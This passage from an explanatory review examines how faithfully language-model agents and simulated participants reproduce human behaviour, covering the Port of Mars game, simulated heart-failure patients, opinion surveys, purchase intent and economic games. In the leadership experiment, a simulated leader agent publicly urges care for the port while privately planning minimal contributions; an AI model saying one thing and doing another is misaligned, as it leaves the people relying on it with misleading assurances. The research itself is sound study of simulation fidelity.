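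| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 3.7 | 32 ± 2.1 | 47.5 ± 8.4 |

#### Dirty cards

When the four groups are ranked by how often they took dirty cards, the order is the same for agents and students. Slumbers and colleagues consider this their best evidence of fidelity. They prefer it to the results on points because taking a dirty card depends less on who else is in the group. This argument is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had published it before running the games.

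Four groups can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If the agents' order were random, it would match the human one exactly with a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. But there were three measures, and a match on any of them would have looked impressive. For three independent measures, the probability of at least one exact match is

1 − (23/24)³ ≈ 0.12

The measures aren't fully independent, since players can turn blocks they don't spend on health into points, so 12% is only a rough estimate. It is still too high for one match out of three to be strong evidence.

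Random order is also an easy baseline to beat. Anyone who reads the personas would guess that the two individualists take more dirty cards than the two communitarians. Someone who made that guess and then tossed a coin to order each pair would match the students' order one time in four.

The human "order" among the individualists also depends on the difference between 14.3% and 14%, and the pilot was too small to settle which group is higher. Of its 95 students, 17 fell on the border between two categories. The other 78 were 11 hierarchical individualists, 26 egalitarian individualists, 33 hierarchical communitarians and 8 egalitarian communitarians. Janssen and colleagues reported no significance test for the differences in dirty-card use and wrote that 19 groups were not enough for rigorous tests of precise hypotheses.

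The order of the groups is uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, generously, that every student had one dirty card available in each of the nine rounds. The hierarchical individualists would then have had 99 chances to take one and the egalitarian communitarians 72. The difference between these two groups was the largest, at 6.3 points, but its standard error would be about 4.8 points, so it would not be statistically significant. The uncertainty would be greater with fewer chances, or if some students were consistently more tempted than others. A second pilot of the same size could easily have put the groups in a different order, and the same agents would then have failed.

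The ranks also don't show that dirty-card use varied more among the agents than among the students. It ranged from 4% to 15% among the agents, a spread of 11 percentage points, which is about 1.7 times the students' 6.3. Suchecki and Florès found the same kind of exaggeration in survey answers, but the human figures here are too uncertain to say how large it is. The agents' rates were close to the students' for the individualists and too low for the communitarians.

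In the SVO experiment, the same model took dirty cards much more often in the same game. Even the most altruistic agent took 20% of those available, more than any of the human groups. The wording of a persona evidently has a large effect on how often an agent takes these cards, so it may partly explain the close match in level for the individualists.

#### Points

The match on points is weaker. Both agents and students had the egalitarian individualists in first place, but the egalitarian communitarians were last among the students and third among the agents. Two human groups tied at 3.2. With tied groups sharing the average of their ranks, the ranks are:

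| | Agents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian individualist | 1 | 1 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 2 | 2.5 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 3 | 4 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 4 | 2.5 |

The Spearman rank correlation between the two columns is 0.63. With only four groups, a random order would produce a correlation at least that high a quarter of the time.

Slumbers and colleagues also measured success differently for agents and students. For the agents, they averaged the points from games in which the port survived. For the students, they used the average finishing position. They explain that they could not control the composition of the human groups, so finishing positions would not have been comparable. A player's position depends on the strength of the group, so someone with few points can still finish first against weak players.

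The 2020 article by Janssen and colleagues gives each cultural group's probability of winning, but not its average finishing position: 31% for egalitarian individualists, 25% for egalitarian communitarians, 18% for hierarchical communitarians and 9% for hierarchical individualists. The agents' rank correlation drops to 0.40 when measured against this order. Slumbers and colleagues saw a good match for both individualist groups, but the human hierarchical individualists were the least likely to win. Their 9% is one winner among 11 students, and a second would have brought them level with the hierarchical communitarians. With so few people, either version of the human ranking is a weak standard for judging the agents.

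#### Health spending

The agents clearly failed to match the students on health spending. The four student groups spent almost the same amount, between 47.5 and 52.5 blocks. The agent groups spent between 13 and 34, and the two communitarian groups spent about twice as much as the two individualist ones. A simulation with good pattern correspondence should have shown no clear link between worldview and spending, because the students showed none. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and call the human result surprising.

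The source of the human figures for health spending is unclear. In the caption to their table, Slumbers and colleagues describe health spending as unavailable in the source experiment, but they include the figures in the table and count them among the available statistics in the text. The 2020 article doesn't give health spending by cultural group. The figures may well come from the original records, since Janssen worked on both studies and the pilot's data are public.

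The students' results are at least plausible. Replacing each round's wear in full takes 45 blocks per player over nine rounds, and the students spent slightly more than that, which would also have covered some damage from events. Janssen and colleagues report that most groups discussed each round how much to invest and agreed to keep health high. If everyone in a group agrees on a fair share and contributes it, worldview can have little effect on health spending, but it can still affect whether someone quietly takes a dirty card. Such an agreement would explain why the students differed a little on dirty cards and hardly at all on health.

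The agents' spending looks more like the sum of five separate personalities. Their four group figures average 24 blocks, roughly the minimum a port needs to survive nine rounds. Their spending was also too low, since even the most generous agents spent less than the least generous group of students.

#### What the personas say

Some of these differences may come from the descriptions themselves. The egalitarian individualist's persona mentions achievement, negotiation and competition, but not equality. Without the label, a reader would probably call it "individualist". The cultural theory behind the survey, which goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas, gives some support for this wording, because it holds that people who feel bound neither by rank nor by a group are typically competitive bargainers. But the students entered this category by giving relatively egalitarian answers, and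 the persona gave the agents no such opinions.

The other personas are uneven in a different way. The egalitarian communitarian was told to avoid decisions that harm anyone, which is close to telling it not to take dirty cards, and it took the fewest. The hierarchical communitarian was told to put the community's welfare first, and it spent the most on health. Slumbers and colleagues suspect that the communitarian descriptions overstate how prosocial such people are, and that this may be one reason for those agents' low scores.

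Comparing the two individualist groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of egalitarian views. Isolating that effect would require two personas with identical sentences about achievement and opposite sentences about equality. A stronger design would give each agent one student's survey answers, as in a silicon sample. The agents would then vary within each cultural group as the students do, instead of all representing the group's pure type.

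### Communication and leadership

Slumbers and colleagues then used the framework for experiments that would be expensive to run with people. Whether this was justified depends on how much the two tests established.

One experiment removed the team meeting. Survival fell from 81% to 71%, and health spending fell at all five angles, significantly at −15°, 0° and 60°. Dirty-card use changed less among the selfish agents, perhaps because agents mostly discussed health and trades in the meetings and rarely mentioned dirty cards. The direction of these effects agrees with a large body of research finding that talking helps people cooperate. It also fits the online study, where surviving groups wrote 10.5% more than failed ones. But the students in that study always had the chat, so their success could have caused them to talk more.

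The fall in survival is less certain than the fall in spending. With 100 games in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in ten. One call to the model wrote the whole meeting, so the experiment compared prompts with a summary of a planning conversation to prompts without one. A persuasive argument from one agent could influence another only if the summary included it.

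The leadership experiment had three versions, each tested over 50 games. In the first, only the leader knew about the role and could choose to reveal it. In the second, everyone knew who the leader was. In the third, everyone except the leader knew. Agents with each of the five SVO angles took turns as leader.

| Who knew about the leader | Survival, averaged over the five leaders |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 83% |
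| Everyone except the leader | 67% |
| Only the leader | 67% |

Slumbers and colleagues conclude that an openly recognised leader helps a group survive, in line with earlier work on shared resources. But they compare only the three versions with a leader. Games with the same five angles and no leader had a survival rate of 81%. Compared with that rate, announcing a leader made almost no difference, and the other two arrangements lowered it. It is hard to see why players who have been told who their leader is would do worse than players without one just because the leader doesn't know. The drop is at least as likely to be a side effect of the changed prompts as a social effect. The human evidence is inconclusive, since in the pilot a clear leader had a small positive effect on a group's score that could easily have been chance.

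Survival was lowest when the 30° or 60° agent led. The proposed explanation is cheap talk, in which a selfish leader urges the others to look after the port and then contributes little. In one game, the −15° leader told the meeting that "the Port's health comes first", then privately planned to spend a minimal amount on it. On this account, generous leaders already give nearly all they can, so making them leaders adds nothing.

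People sometimes behave like this, but the mismatch could also come from how the model was called. One call wrote the leader's speech as part of a conversation between five characters, and a separate call made the plan. Agents without any strategy could show the same mismatch if the model tended to write agreeable meetings and then followed the persona more closely when it allocated blocks. Comparing the gap between words and spending in games the −15° agent leads with the gap in other games would help to separate the two explanations.

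## Can a model pass some of the tests and still lack fidelity?

Slumbers and colleagues, including Joel Leibo, ran only two of the four tests on their Port of Mars agents. Leibo had already helped run all four on simulated heart patients, in a 2024 study by Amirova and colleagues. GPT-3.5 passed several of the tests in that study, but the researchers concluded that it was not faithful enough to answer their research question. They used the 15 December 2022 version, so their verdict on the model is out of date, but their way of applying the tests to interviews is still useful.

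### Sixteen patients and their simulated counterparts

The researchers wanted to know what encourages older people with heart failure to be physically active and what holds them back. Exercise is good for these patients, but most do too little. The human data came from interviews of 15 to 85 minutes with 16 patients aged 70 or over at a London hospital trust.

For each patient, the team wrote a persona with the same age, gender, other illnesses and history of heart attacks. It also stated whether the person had a cardiac implant and lived in a city or the countryside. Every persona had an active version ("fairly physically active") and a sedentary one ("very little physical activity most days"), which made 32 simulated patients. The team had GPT-3.5 invent the opening questions and answers to give each simulated patient some individual details. A researcher then asked the questions from the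 human interviews in a fixed order.

To compare the transcripts, coders assigned each relevant quote to one of the 14 domains in the Theoretical Domains Framework, which cover influences on behaviour such as goals, emotion and social influences. Three coders agreed closely on the simulated interviews (Krippendorff's alpha 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The simulated patients talked more than the human ones, so the researchers compared the share of quotes in each domain rather than the number.

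Argyle and colleagues designed their four criteria for written survey answers. Amirova and colleagues adapted the criteria to free speech by splitting two of them into parts.

| Criterion | Question for an interview | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test: content | Would a patient hold these beliefs? | Partly met |
| Turing test: hyper-accuracy | Would a patient know this so exactly? | Not met |
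| Turing test: structure and tone | Would a patient put it this way? | Not met |
| Backward continuity | Can a reader work out the persona from the interview? | Met |
| Explicit forward continuity | Does the interview keep the details that the persona states? | Met |
| Inferred forward continuity | Do likely but unstated details appear? | Weak |
| Pattern correspondence | Do active and sedentary patients differ as they do among people? | Judged satisfactory |

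### Passing by reciting the persona

When the interviewer asked about his activity level, a simulated 80-year-old called Robert mentioned his age, heart failure, aortic stenosis, pulmonary hypertension, diabetes, heart attack, arthritis, cardiac device and home in the countryside before saying that he did very little physical activity. Robert was an extreme case, but all the simulated patients gave a similar answer early in the interview. The researchers could therefore easily identify each patient's gender, illnesses, place of residence and activity level, although they gave no success rate.

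A program could copy its persona into the first answer and reply "I try to stay positive" to every later question. It would pass the same test perfectly, because the first answer alone reveals the persona.

The program would also pass on explicit forward continuity, because every stated detail appears in the transcript. GPT-3.5's two clearest passes came largely from its habit of repeating the details it was given, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The same habit counts against it in the Turing test, since few people list their medical details when asked how much they walk.

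A harder test of backward continuity would remove every sentence that states the patient's background from both human and simulated transcripts before readers see them. GPT-3.5's interviews would still contain at least one clue to a patient's gender. Simulated women often mentioned their husbands, but no simulated man mentioned a wife or partner. This difference could help readers guess correctly, but Amirova and colleagues count it as a bias.

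A model is less able to pass the test of inferred forward continuity by reciting its persona. Most of the human patients brought up retirement unprompted, and some described how quickly their activity had changed afterwards. The simulated patients did not, although retirement was easy to guess from their ages. They also left out medical treatment and major life events unless the persona mentioned them.

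The husbands that GPT-3.5 added complicate this result, because the personas didn't mention marriage either. The model could evidently add unstated details, but it added some that fit a stereotype and missed one that most patients considered worth mentioning. To tell a good inference from a stereotype, researchers need to know how often real patients with the same background mention the detail.

### Similar topics, different beliefs

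People and simulated patients had the same six leading domains: goals, beliefs about consequences, surroundings and resources, beliefs about their own capabilities, social influences, and behavioural regulation, which covers planning and self-monitoring. This was the main evidence that the content matched. The shares within these domains were less similar.

| Patients | Topic | Share of quotes, people | Share of quotes, simulated |
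|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Good consequences of activity | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Sedentary | Helpful influence of other people | 3.6% | 11.5% |
| Active | Bad consequences of activity | 1.4% | 7.9% |

All three differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The beliefs themselves differed too. Human patients exercised out of habit or boredom, and pain and breathlessness put them off. The simulated patients were more likely to talk about setting reminders and making exercise fun, and failing to reach their goals discouraged them.

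For pattern correspondence, Amirova and colleagues compared active with sedentary simulated patients. Behavioural regulation made up 17.1% of the active patients' quotes and 9.9% of the sedentary patients'. For goals, the shares were 9.3% and 2.5%, and for positive beliefs about their own capabilities, 2.0% and 0.2%. The human interviews contained too few quotes to test the same differences for significance. They nevertheless judged the correspondence satisfactory, because these three domains were also important influences among the human participants.

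That reading is generous, and the criterion is better described as undecided than as met. It concerns the difference between active and sedentary people, and a domain can matter to people without mattering more to the active ones. The figures in the table also raise some doubt. Sedentary people seldom mentioned the benefits of activity, and active people hardly mentioned its drawbacks, whereas simulated patients brought up both much more often. If people's beliefs about exercise are related to how much they do, the simulation may have weakened that relationship. The study's methods section lists these comparisons under pattern correspondence, but the results section presents the differences as evidence about content.

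### Structure, tone and hyper-accuracy

The failures on structure and tone are easier to see. One real patient stopped to silence the phone alarm for his morning pill, then forgot what he had been saying. Another said they disliked walking because they were lazy and a Leo. When the interviewer asked a 77-year-old woman whether her mood affected how much she exercised, she said she didn't know, because she had always exercised. Mary, a simulated woman of the same age, answered a similar question with a long paragraph about good moods, bad moods, stress relief, depression and advice from her therapist. Another simulated patient answered in bullet points.

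Of the 16 people, 12 were polite but neutral, three were very friendly and one was hesitant. All 32 simulated patients were friendly, confident and keen on solutions.

Some of this contrast may come from the set-up. The human transcripts record speech, with an interviewer who could adapt the questions, while GPT-3.5 produced written text. Its prompt also described the participant as an actor performing for an audience. These differences could explain the missing hesitations and some of the enthusiasm, but they are unlikely to explain the bullet points.

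Hyper-accuracy distortion is a model's tendency to give correct answers that the person it is simulating would be unlikely to give. For example, a simulated five-year-old might explain how galaxies form. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) recounts that Aher and colleagues encountered the distortion when they used language models to reproduce classic experiments.

In the heart-failure interviews, a simulated patient called David said his cardiologist had recommended at least 150 minutes of moderate aerobic exercise a week and muscle-strengthening at least twice a week. This is official guidance almost word for word, and it is correct, so checking the facts would not reveal a problem. One well-informed patient might remember the 150-minute figure, but most of the simulated patients quoted World Health Organization guidelines, which would be very unusual in 32 relaxed conversations with people in their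 seventies and eighties.

### Why the researchers rejected the simulation

Amirova and colleagues judged the simulation by its purpose, which was to learn how to help these patients become more active, rather than by counting passes and failures. Its errors affected that purpose directly. A clinic that relied on the simulated interviews would probably offer goal-setting and reminders, and might pay too little attention to pain, breathlessness, habit and the change of routine after retirement.

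The researchers suggest several causes. GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a lot of health psychology, which describes people acting on reasons and intentions, and on far less text from patients who exercise out of habit. It also seemed unable to separate a clinician's knowledge from a patient's, which they call source blindness. Training against medical misinformation may have brought its answers closer to official advice, and training to be helpful may explain why the simulated patients were so resourceful. The researchers expected lower fidelity for other groups, because they thought the training data probably represented people like their London sample well, making them comparatively easy to simulate.

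They repeated some of the interviews using GPT-4 and different temperatures. The barriers and enablers stayed much the same, but GPT-4 added stage directions, such as Linda nodding thoughtfully before she spoke.

### Interviews with newer models

Newer models can sound much more like people. The best evidence comes from *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated participants, built to test AI interviewers, with 450 human participants interviewed by the same systems. One of its three topics, obesity and weight management, is close to the subject of the heart-failure interviews. Three annotators with experience in qualitative research rated the realism of 100 excerpts, half of them human, on a four-point scale. Participants simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.51 and human participants 3.34 (p = 0.28).

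These figures imply a standard error of about 0.16, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to +0.43. The simulated excerpts are therefore unlikely to have been noticeably less realistic. The simulated participants were also not always amicable. When one interviewer kept repeating a question, a simulated participant complained of having answered it "like five times now", much as a human participant did.

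Much of this realism came from the design. Each simulated participant had low, medium or high levels of six traits, including talkativeness, memory and willingness to disclose sensitive information. The annotators could identify every trait except memory. Each participant also had 200 generated memories, and for every answer the model received the five that seemed most relevant, with random errors to imitate forgetting. These memories may reduce hyper-accuracy by giving the model something personal to draw on.

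However, six of each participant's memories contained findings from published interview studies. Ivey and colleagues were testing whether an interviewer could draw this information out, so their results don't show that Gemini would have produced it without those memories. In a heart-failure version of their system, the researchers might have included retirement in the memories, and its appearance in the interview would then not be evidence of inferred continuity.

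Simulated and human participants also differed in how they handled discomfort. People who disliked a question often didn't say so during the interview but reported it in the survey afterwards. Simulated participants tended to say they didn't want to talk about it. The interviewer then moved on, whereas it might have kept probing a person who showed no discomfort.

Short excerpts may also make a model seem more faithful than it is. In *Simulacrum of Stories* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), 19 qualitative researchers used a language model to recreate interviews from their own projects. They were surprised at first by how much its stories resembled those of their human participants, but noticed basic limitations as the conversations went on.

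Researchers had similar complaints about much newer models. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 researchers to rehearse their own interviews with participants simulated by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers found the answers plausible but too articulate, cooperative and complete, and nine worried that the interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulties. One simulated participant, told to be hesitant, began every answer with "um". A researcher who works with deaf and hard-of-hearing people found the language too advanced to practise the rephrasing that such interviews often need. The study had no matching human interviews for comparison, and the researchers knew that the participants were simulated, which may have made them more critical.

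Studies of written answers point to some of the same weaknesses in content and tone. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated participants gave different reasons from people even when they chose the same option. People more often mentioned feelings and objected to unfamiliar wording, which the models took at face value. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that simulated answers used happier language than people's answers, with average scores of 5.99 and 5.60.

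None of these studies repeated the heart-failure interviews with a current model, so it is unclear whether one would bring up retirement or leave out the guidelines. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found a related problem when people and simulated patients used the same AI assistants to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what care to seek. The simulated patients did better than people on average, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and experimental condition, all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher.

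## Do recent models reproduce human patterns?

Since the heart-failure study, researchers have compared newer models with much larger human data sets. The models often come close to the overall human result on familiar political questions. They are less accurate on differences between groups and between individuals, and least accurate on how behaviour develops over time.

### Opinion surveys

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, which polls the American public, published a test of "digital twins", simulated participants meant to copy particular people. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, reports that the twins typically exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

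The over-determination that Suchecki and Florès described could cause both errors. If a persona contains a fact relevant to the question, simulated participants' answers depend too much on that fact. If it doesn't, nearly all of them may give the same answer, as GPT-5-mini's simulated Europeans did when asked about their interest in politics.

Exaggeration can leave a researcher worse off than having no information about groups at all. In the earlier worked example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B supported a policy. Someone who ignored the groups and predicted 50% for both would miss each by 10 points. The exaggerating model, with 90% and 10%, misses each by 30. If a model's overall figure is right and its gap is k times the human gap, then

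error for each group = |k − 1| × half the human gap

Ignoring the groups means k = 0, so a model does worse than that as soon as it more than doubles the gap.

Current models often do worse. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The personas represented groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. On average, the models predicted a group's answers less accurately than the survey's overall average would have. They exaggerated group differences on some topics and flattened them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. This last failure is the most serious for pattern correspondence. If every gap were too large by the same factor, a researcher could shrink them all to the right size, but that correction would not put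 the groups in the right order.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked at links between opinions instead. They compared the correlations among 52 items in responses from 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. One of their measures was how much of the variation a single underlying dimension could explain. This share is high when a person's view on one issue predicts their views on most others. They concluded that the personas distort the structure of human beliefs.

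In the polling firm Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the human result on frequently asked political questions, but the error for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of that error may come from the human data. A percentage based on 25 respondents has a standard error of up to 10 points, so a second human survey could also differ a good deal from the first.

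Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that the simulation did worse on a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. The simulation showed the wrong side in the lead. It also overstated support for both positions, because hardly any simulated participants said "don't know".

Elections are a useful test because a model can't have been trained on results that don't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with polling averages from the same day for 14 races. In estimating the margin between the two parties, the synthetic data had a root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. The synthetic data did somewhat worse, but 14 races are too few to establish how large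 the difference usually is.

Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. Pew's work also depends on human surveys. But Ratto's results, which come from different surveys, make it unlikely that the errors with groups are due to who did the testing.

### Purchase intentions

The most favourable large comparison comes from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Asking models directly for a rating produced an unrealistic distribution, so they had each simulated consumer write a short reply about how likely it was to buy the product. They then measured how close the reply was in meaning to a reference statement for each point on the rating scale.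 A reply between "likely" and "very likely" counted partly towards both.

With this method, the simulated product ratings reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. The similarity between the human and simulated rating distributions was above 0.85, where 1 means identical.

The researchers work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, a maker of personal care products. Both companies stand to gain if simulated consumers replace paid panels, so an independent replication would be useful. A strength of the design is that the surveys were a company's own market research, so their results were probably not in the models' training data.

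The headline figure measures how well the simulation reproduces differences between products. That may be enough for a company that wants to know which of ten toothpastes people like best, but a high score doesn't show whether the simulation also captures how older and younger buyers differ. The result also covers only one type of question in one product category, where most people share a rough idea of what makes a product appealing.

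### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues put the full transcript of each person's two-hour interview into the prompt, which gave the model far more information than a list of traits. In the original results, as summarised in *AI-generated survey data*, the resulting agents reached 0.85 of the noise ceiling, compared with 0.71 for agents given only demographic facts and 0.70 for those given a short persona.

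The agents also took part in five experiments. The human participants replicated four of the five original findings, and the agents replicated the same four. Effect sizes in the two groups correlated at 0.98. With only five effects, a rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.72 to almost 1, but even the lower end would be a good result.

This is some of the best evidence for simulated participants, but to interpret the 0.85, we need to know what a prediction with no information about the individual would score.

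#### How the average answer can score well

Suppose Ana and Ben rate, from 0 to 100, how much they enjoy three things, and a model predicts the average rating for both of them.

| | Holidays | Opera | Dental visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | 5 |
| Prediction for both | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The predictions miss by 8.3 points on average, an accuracy of 91.7 out of 100. Across the three questions, they correlate at 0.97 with Ana's ratings and 0.96 with Ben's. These correlations are high because nearly everyone prefers holidays to dental visits, but the predictions don't show which of the two people would rather go to the opera.

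Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked whether real simulations do better than this. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the human answers and the model's:

d = human answer − average human answer

d̂ = model's answer − average human answer

R² = Corr(d, d̂)²

Ana's three deviations are +10, −10 and +5. A model that always predicts the average predicts deviations of zero, so it explains none of hers. R² therefore measures only how well a model predicts the differences between people.

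They applied this to four public data sets, using predictions from the original studies or from the models those studies released. The accuracy columns range from 0 to 100.

| Human data | Model | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, average answer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 people | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
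| Argyle and colleagues' 2016 election survey, four attitude items | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the simulation. GPT-3, by far the oldest model, had the highest R², presumably because political attitudes are easier to predict from a political persona than most other answers.

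Richer personas improved GPT-4.1's predictions but left most of the differences between people unexplained. In the 18 new studies, R² rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with each participant's earlier survey records. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, R² fell to at most 0.04%, so GPT-4.1 was using information about the person.

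The average human answer is a baseline for interpreting a simulation's accuracy. It isn't an alternative to simulation for a new survey, because calculating it requires the human answers that the simulation is supposed to replace. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Only six compared them with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

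#### What the models miss

A model could fail to predict deviations simply because people answer carelessly or change their minds. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They split the variance in the deviations into three parts:

- 6.4% was a stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others on most questions.
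- 54.8% was stable but specific to the question, like Ben's liking for opera.
- 38.8% changed between the two occasions.

The first two parts add up to 61.2%, the most any model could explain. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3%, about 9% of that limit, and recovered only about a tenth of the large question-specific part. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part, so much of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

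The personas may not have contained the relevant information. If nobody has asked Ben about music, his record can't reveal much about opera. But part of the problem lies with the models. In the 18 new studies, a regression on the same survey records explained 9.0% of the deviations, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1. In Twin-2K-500, the regression explained 15.4%, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, while the models had to infer how a person's record related to their answer without that data.

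Training a model on human answers did not solve this. It raised the variation in GPT-4.1's answers to a question from 63% to 93% of the variation in people's answers. But the question-specific part that the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, so the variation was less often in the right people.

#### What this means for the interview agents

In Twin-2K-500, the simulation reached 89.0% of the participants' own consistency, higher than the 85% in Park and colleagues' study. But predicting the average answer for every participant reached 92.6%. A high score relative to participants' own consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model captures anything about a particular person.

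Ahn and colleagues' results don't show that Park and colleagues' agents were only predicting averages, because Ahn and colleagues did not test those agents and used different questions and scores. The rise from 0.71 with demographic facts to 0.85 with an interview suggests that the transcripts helped a great deal. Part of that gain could still have come from better predictions of the average. If demographic personas made the model give stereotyped answers, a long interview might have moved its answers back towards what most people say. Swapping the transcripts among participants would test this, since accuracy would fall only a little if the transcripts had just made the answers less stereotyped.

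Researchers at Prolific also tried interviews but were less enthusiastic about the result. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they simulated 996 Americans with personas ranging from no information to verbatim interview transcripts. The researchers, whose company recruits human participants, recommend the method for exploratory work but advise against using it in place of measurement.

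#### Why a low R² doesn't refute group fidelity

Algorithmic fidelity concerns groups, and a model that simulates groups perfectly can still have a very low R² when its answers are compared with those of individuals. In the invented country, where 30% of city voters and 70% of rural voters support the candidate, where voters live explains about 15% of the variance in votes. Suppose a model gets both percentages exactly right and draws each simulated vote at random from them. The correlation between the simulated votes and those of the matched voters is then only 0.15, which gives an R² of 2.4%.

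If the model instead gave every persona its more likely vote, it would predict individuals better, and R² would rise to 15%. But it would represent both groups worse, because every city voter would oppose the candidate and every country voter would support her.

The small percentages in the table aren't enough on their own to conclude that a model lacks fidelity. They do rule out inferring correct patterns from high accuracy. A model that predicted the average answer for everyone would be more accurate than all four simulations but would show no differences between groups.

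### Behaviour in games

Bin Tareaf notes that the interview agents also did less well in interactive economic games. His own benchmark, SILICA (August 2026), consists entirely of games. He ran 12 openly available models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the main runs the agents had a plain persona, so these runs test whether groups of agents behave like groups of people in general.

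| Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|
| In the first round, players put about half their points into a shared pot | 8 of 11 |
| By the tenth round, they put in about 15% | 0 of 11 |
| In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate 20% to 50% of the time | 0 of 12 |
| A player dividing a sum offers the other about 40% | 1 of 12 |
| A group choosing among ten names settles on one | 10 of 12 |

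For the contributions and offers, a match required passing an equivalence test.

The shared-pot game shows the problem most clearly. Four players receive 20 points each round and decide how many to contribute. Every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each of the four, so the group gains but the contributor loses. Human players usually start by contributing about half their points and give less as the game goes on. Of the 11 models, seven gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same amount and only one gave less. In a simple program whose players adjust to what others contribute, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as they do among people, so the human decline is not especially hard to reproduce.

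Even the first-round matches with human behavior are limited, because three of the eight models gave the same average contribution, to two decimal places, in every run, whereas the average would vary between human groups.

The models often got the effect of punishment wrong as well. People contribute more when they can pay to take points from free riders, but this option significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with usable data. A researcher using those four models to compare rules for a shared resource would have rejected a rule that works with people.

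These results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which are far larger. But four of the five newer models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about the same amount regardless of the risk, which suggests that size alone hasn't removed the problem.

### When a match comes from memory

Slumbers and colleagues chose Port of Mars partly because models' training text probably includes descriptions of the standard laboratory games. The same concern applies to any test of pattern correspondence that compares a model's output with human data from its training text.

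Suppose a model was trained on text reporting that 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. Given personas from the two groups, it could reproduce those percentages almost exactly. Passing the test this way would give no reason to trust the model on a policy nobody has yet asked about.

Language models can learn about people only from text, so learning from text is not in itself the problem. A model that has learned why people refuse insulting offers could apply that knowledge in new situations, but one that has learned only the published result will repeat it even when people's reasons for refusing no longer apply.

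Bin Tareaf therefore changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer earned the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who rejects receives 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it. Only offers between roughly 30 and 40 can show whether a model follows the human pattern or maximises its points. Models playing the proposer seldom made such offers, so Bin Tareaf presented every model with the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

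The largest model, Qwen3-32B, behaved as follows in the altered game:

| Offer | Choice that earns more | Familiar human rule | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Reject | Reject | Rejected |
| 33 | Reject | Accept | Accepted |
| 37 | Reject | Accept | Accepted |

It gave up 7 points on the second offer and 3 on the third. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason before answering, set its threshold for accepting at 40. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B didn't respond to the payoffs and accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. It can't have been repeating the human result either.

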